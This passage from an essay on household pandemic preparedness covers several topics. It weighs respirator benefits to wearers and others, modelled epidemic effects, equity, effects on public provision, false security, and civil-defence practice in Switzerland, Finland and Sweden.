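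Now suppose one of the ten other customers is infected instead of the wearer. The same respirator lowers the wearer's risk by 9 percentage points, from 9.5 to 0.5 per cent. This is a tenth of the benefit in the first case, but it is ten times as likely to arise if everyone is equally likely to be infected. If the respirator also works equally well in both directions, half of its benefit in the pharmacy goes to other people. A buyer who considers only personal risk therefore counts only half of the benefit and has no reason to avoid a valve. This gives governments a reason to subsidise valveless models.

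How much household precautions slow an epidemic depends on how contagious the disease is. Suppose a fifth of the population takes precautions that reduce both their chance of catching the disease and their chance of passing it on to a tenth of what they were. In a simple model where everyone mixes evenly, the reproduction number falls by about 20 per cent. If other measures had already brought it down to 1.2, it would fall to 0.96 and the outbreak would shrink. Without the household precautions, the disease would eventually infect 31 per cent of people.

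If the reproduction number started at 3, the epidemic would still grow, and the share of unprepared people who caught the disease would fall only from 94 to 88 per cent. In a city of one million, preparedness would prevent about 48,000 infections among unprepared people and about 150,000 in the prepared group. If 5 per cent of infections led to a hospital stay, hospitals would have about 9,900 fewer patients over the epidemic, three-quarters of them from the prepared group.

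Real households would do less well, because people take their masks off at home and tend to mix with others who behave as they do. If prepared families mostly met each other, their precautions would protect everyone else less.

### Does private preparation favour the well-off?

Household preparedness depends to some extent on income. O'Connell and colleagues found that all income groups bought extra food before the British lockdown, but wealthier households increased their purchases the most. *How much did we help?*, an account by Project N95, a nonprofit seller of protective equipment, notes that the people at highest risk from COVID-19 were also the least able to afford good masks.

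Some people can't afford respirators, which is a good reason to give them respirators but a weaker reason for others not to buy their own in a normal year. A purchase then doesn't leave anyone else short, and it could later reduce competition for scarce masks. Buying a respirator during a shortage, however, takes protection from people with less money.

Free distribution can work, but it has often come late or on a small scale. Project N95 gave away about 5.3 million of the 37 million masks, tests and other items it delivered. The US government offered the public 400 million free N95s in early 2022, almost two years after the pandemic began. In the Bangladesh trial, free masks combined with reminders tripled the share of people who wore masks properly. A giveaway before a pandemic would need to include help with fitting, or many of the respirators would leak.

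### Does it weaken support for public provision?

Household preparedness may weaken support for public preparedness. The sociologist Andrew Szasz made the best-known case for this effect in *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007), arguing that people who buy bottled water feel protected and so put less pressure on governments to keep tap water clean. Families with respirators might similarly lose interest in a public stockpile for power-plant workers.

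No study appears to have tested whether household pandemic equipment weakens support for public measures, but experiments on climate policy give the idea some support. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could choose a painless measure to encourage green electricity. The effect shrank when people were told how little the painless measure would achieve. By the same reasoning, public advice on household supplies should explain that these supplies can't replace a working water system.

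Private and public efforts can also support each other. The Federation of American Scientists wants the federal emergency agency to recommend reusable respirators for household kits under the same programme that equips workers. People who have tried a respirator at home may be more willing to wear one at work. Both effects are plausible, but there is too little evidence to tell which is larger.

### Does it create false security?

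People who feel protected may take more risks. A 2021 study of phone location data estimated that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after their states required masks, and went to restaurants more often. States often introduced mask rules as they reopened businesses, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In the Bangladesh trial, by contrast, more people kept their distance in villages where staff promoted masks. That trial was randomised, so it is better evidence, but its staff also kept reminding people about the disease.

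A respirator doesn't protect people who take it off to eat in a restaurant. If it cuts the inhaled dose 22-fold, two hours without it give the same dose as 44 hours with it on in equally contaminated air. The danger is therefore greatest if owning a respirator makes people comfortable with activities that require taking it off.

A mask that leaks or a filter that expired years ago can also create a false sense of security, which is another reason to do a fit test and check the dates.

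### Civil defence in Switzerland, Finland and Sweden

Some governments already expect households to help prepare for disasters. Switzerland has about nine million shelter places, roughly one for each resident, because its laws have required them since the 1960s. Property owners must build a shelter or pay towards a public one. Finland has places for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people and requires developers to include shelters in large buildings. Sweden has about seven million places for more than ten million people.

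*The Four Pillars* notes that Swiss and Finnish shelters are also built to withstand biological and chemical threats, although the two countries have only about 0.2 per cent of the world's people. Such shelters could help for a while if the outdoor air were contaminated, but they could be dangerous in a pandemic that spreads between people. Swiss standards allow as little as 3 m³ of filtered air per person per hour. In a shelter for 50 people, one person who emitted 45 quanta an hour would raise the concentration to 0.3 quanta per cubic metre, ignoring settling and decay. Someone sitting there for 20 hours would inhale about 3 quanta and have a 95 per cent chance of infection.

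Of the three countries, Switzerland gave the clearest advice about masks. Before COVID-19, its pandemic plan recommended that households keep 50 surgical-type masks per person. Shops still sold out of masks in early 2020, which suggests that few families had followed the advice, and officials at first told healthy people that they did not need masks. Finland and Sweden appear to have no similar national advice to keep respirators, and their household guidance mainly covers food, water, heat and information.

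Finland relied more on the state. Its National Emergency Supply Agency had kept medical stockpiles since the Cold War, and it released masks to hospitals in March 2020. The stockpiles helped at first, but the agency had to order more masks within weeks, and some of those it bought from China failed tests for hospital use. Sweden had closed many of its emergency stockpiles after the Cold War, so it had less to draw on. It has been rebuilding its civil defence since the mid-2010s, and in 2024 it sent every household an updated booklet on how to prepare for crisis or war.

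The Swiss experience shows that printed advice alone does not get people to buy masks. Shelters are different because the law assigns someone to pay for them. Someone also has to replace stored masks before they expire. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a campaign to persuade one government to fund a regularly rotated six-month supply for critical workers. Hospitals could use the oldest disposable masks each year and replace them with new ones.

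### What to buy, share and supply publicly

A respirator has to fit its wearer's face, so it makes sense for each person to own one. Neighbours can share equipment that each of them needs only occasionally. Governments and employers are better placed to pay for protection that mainly benefits people other than the buyer.

| Buy privately | Share locally | Supply publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted respirator | Fit-test kit | Respirators for vital workers and people who can't afford them |
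| Food and regular medicine | Shopping for people who are isolating | Working water, power and pharmacies |
| Filter for the sickroom | Spare fans and filters, particle counter | Clean air in hospitals and other vital workplaces |
| Thermometer | Lamps for a hall or place of worship | Disease surveillance and vaccines |

Sharing works best when people arrange it beforehand. Ten households can split a $70 particle counter for $7 each, and one person can learn to use it properly. They should do any fit tests before an outbreak, because a tester who visits ten homes during a pandemic could carry the infection between them. They also need to agree on the order in which homes get shared filters, starting with those where someone is ill.

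A household can protect the people it relies on. An older person may depend on a paid carer who visits several homes a day and has no respirator. In the earlier example of a nurse working 100 shifts, a $30 respirator cut the risk of infection from 39 to 5 per cent. Giving the carer a fitted respirator without a valve could do more for the older person than a second air filter, because the visits would be less likely to stop. It would also protect the carer's other clients.
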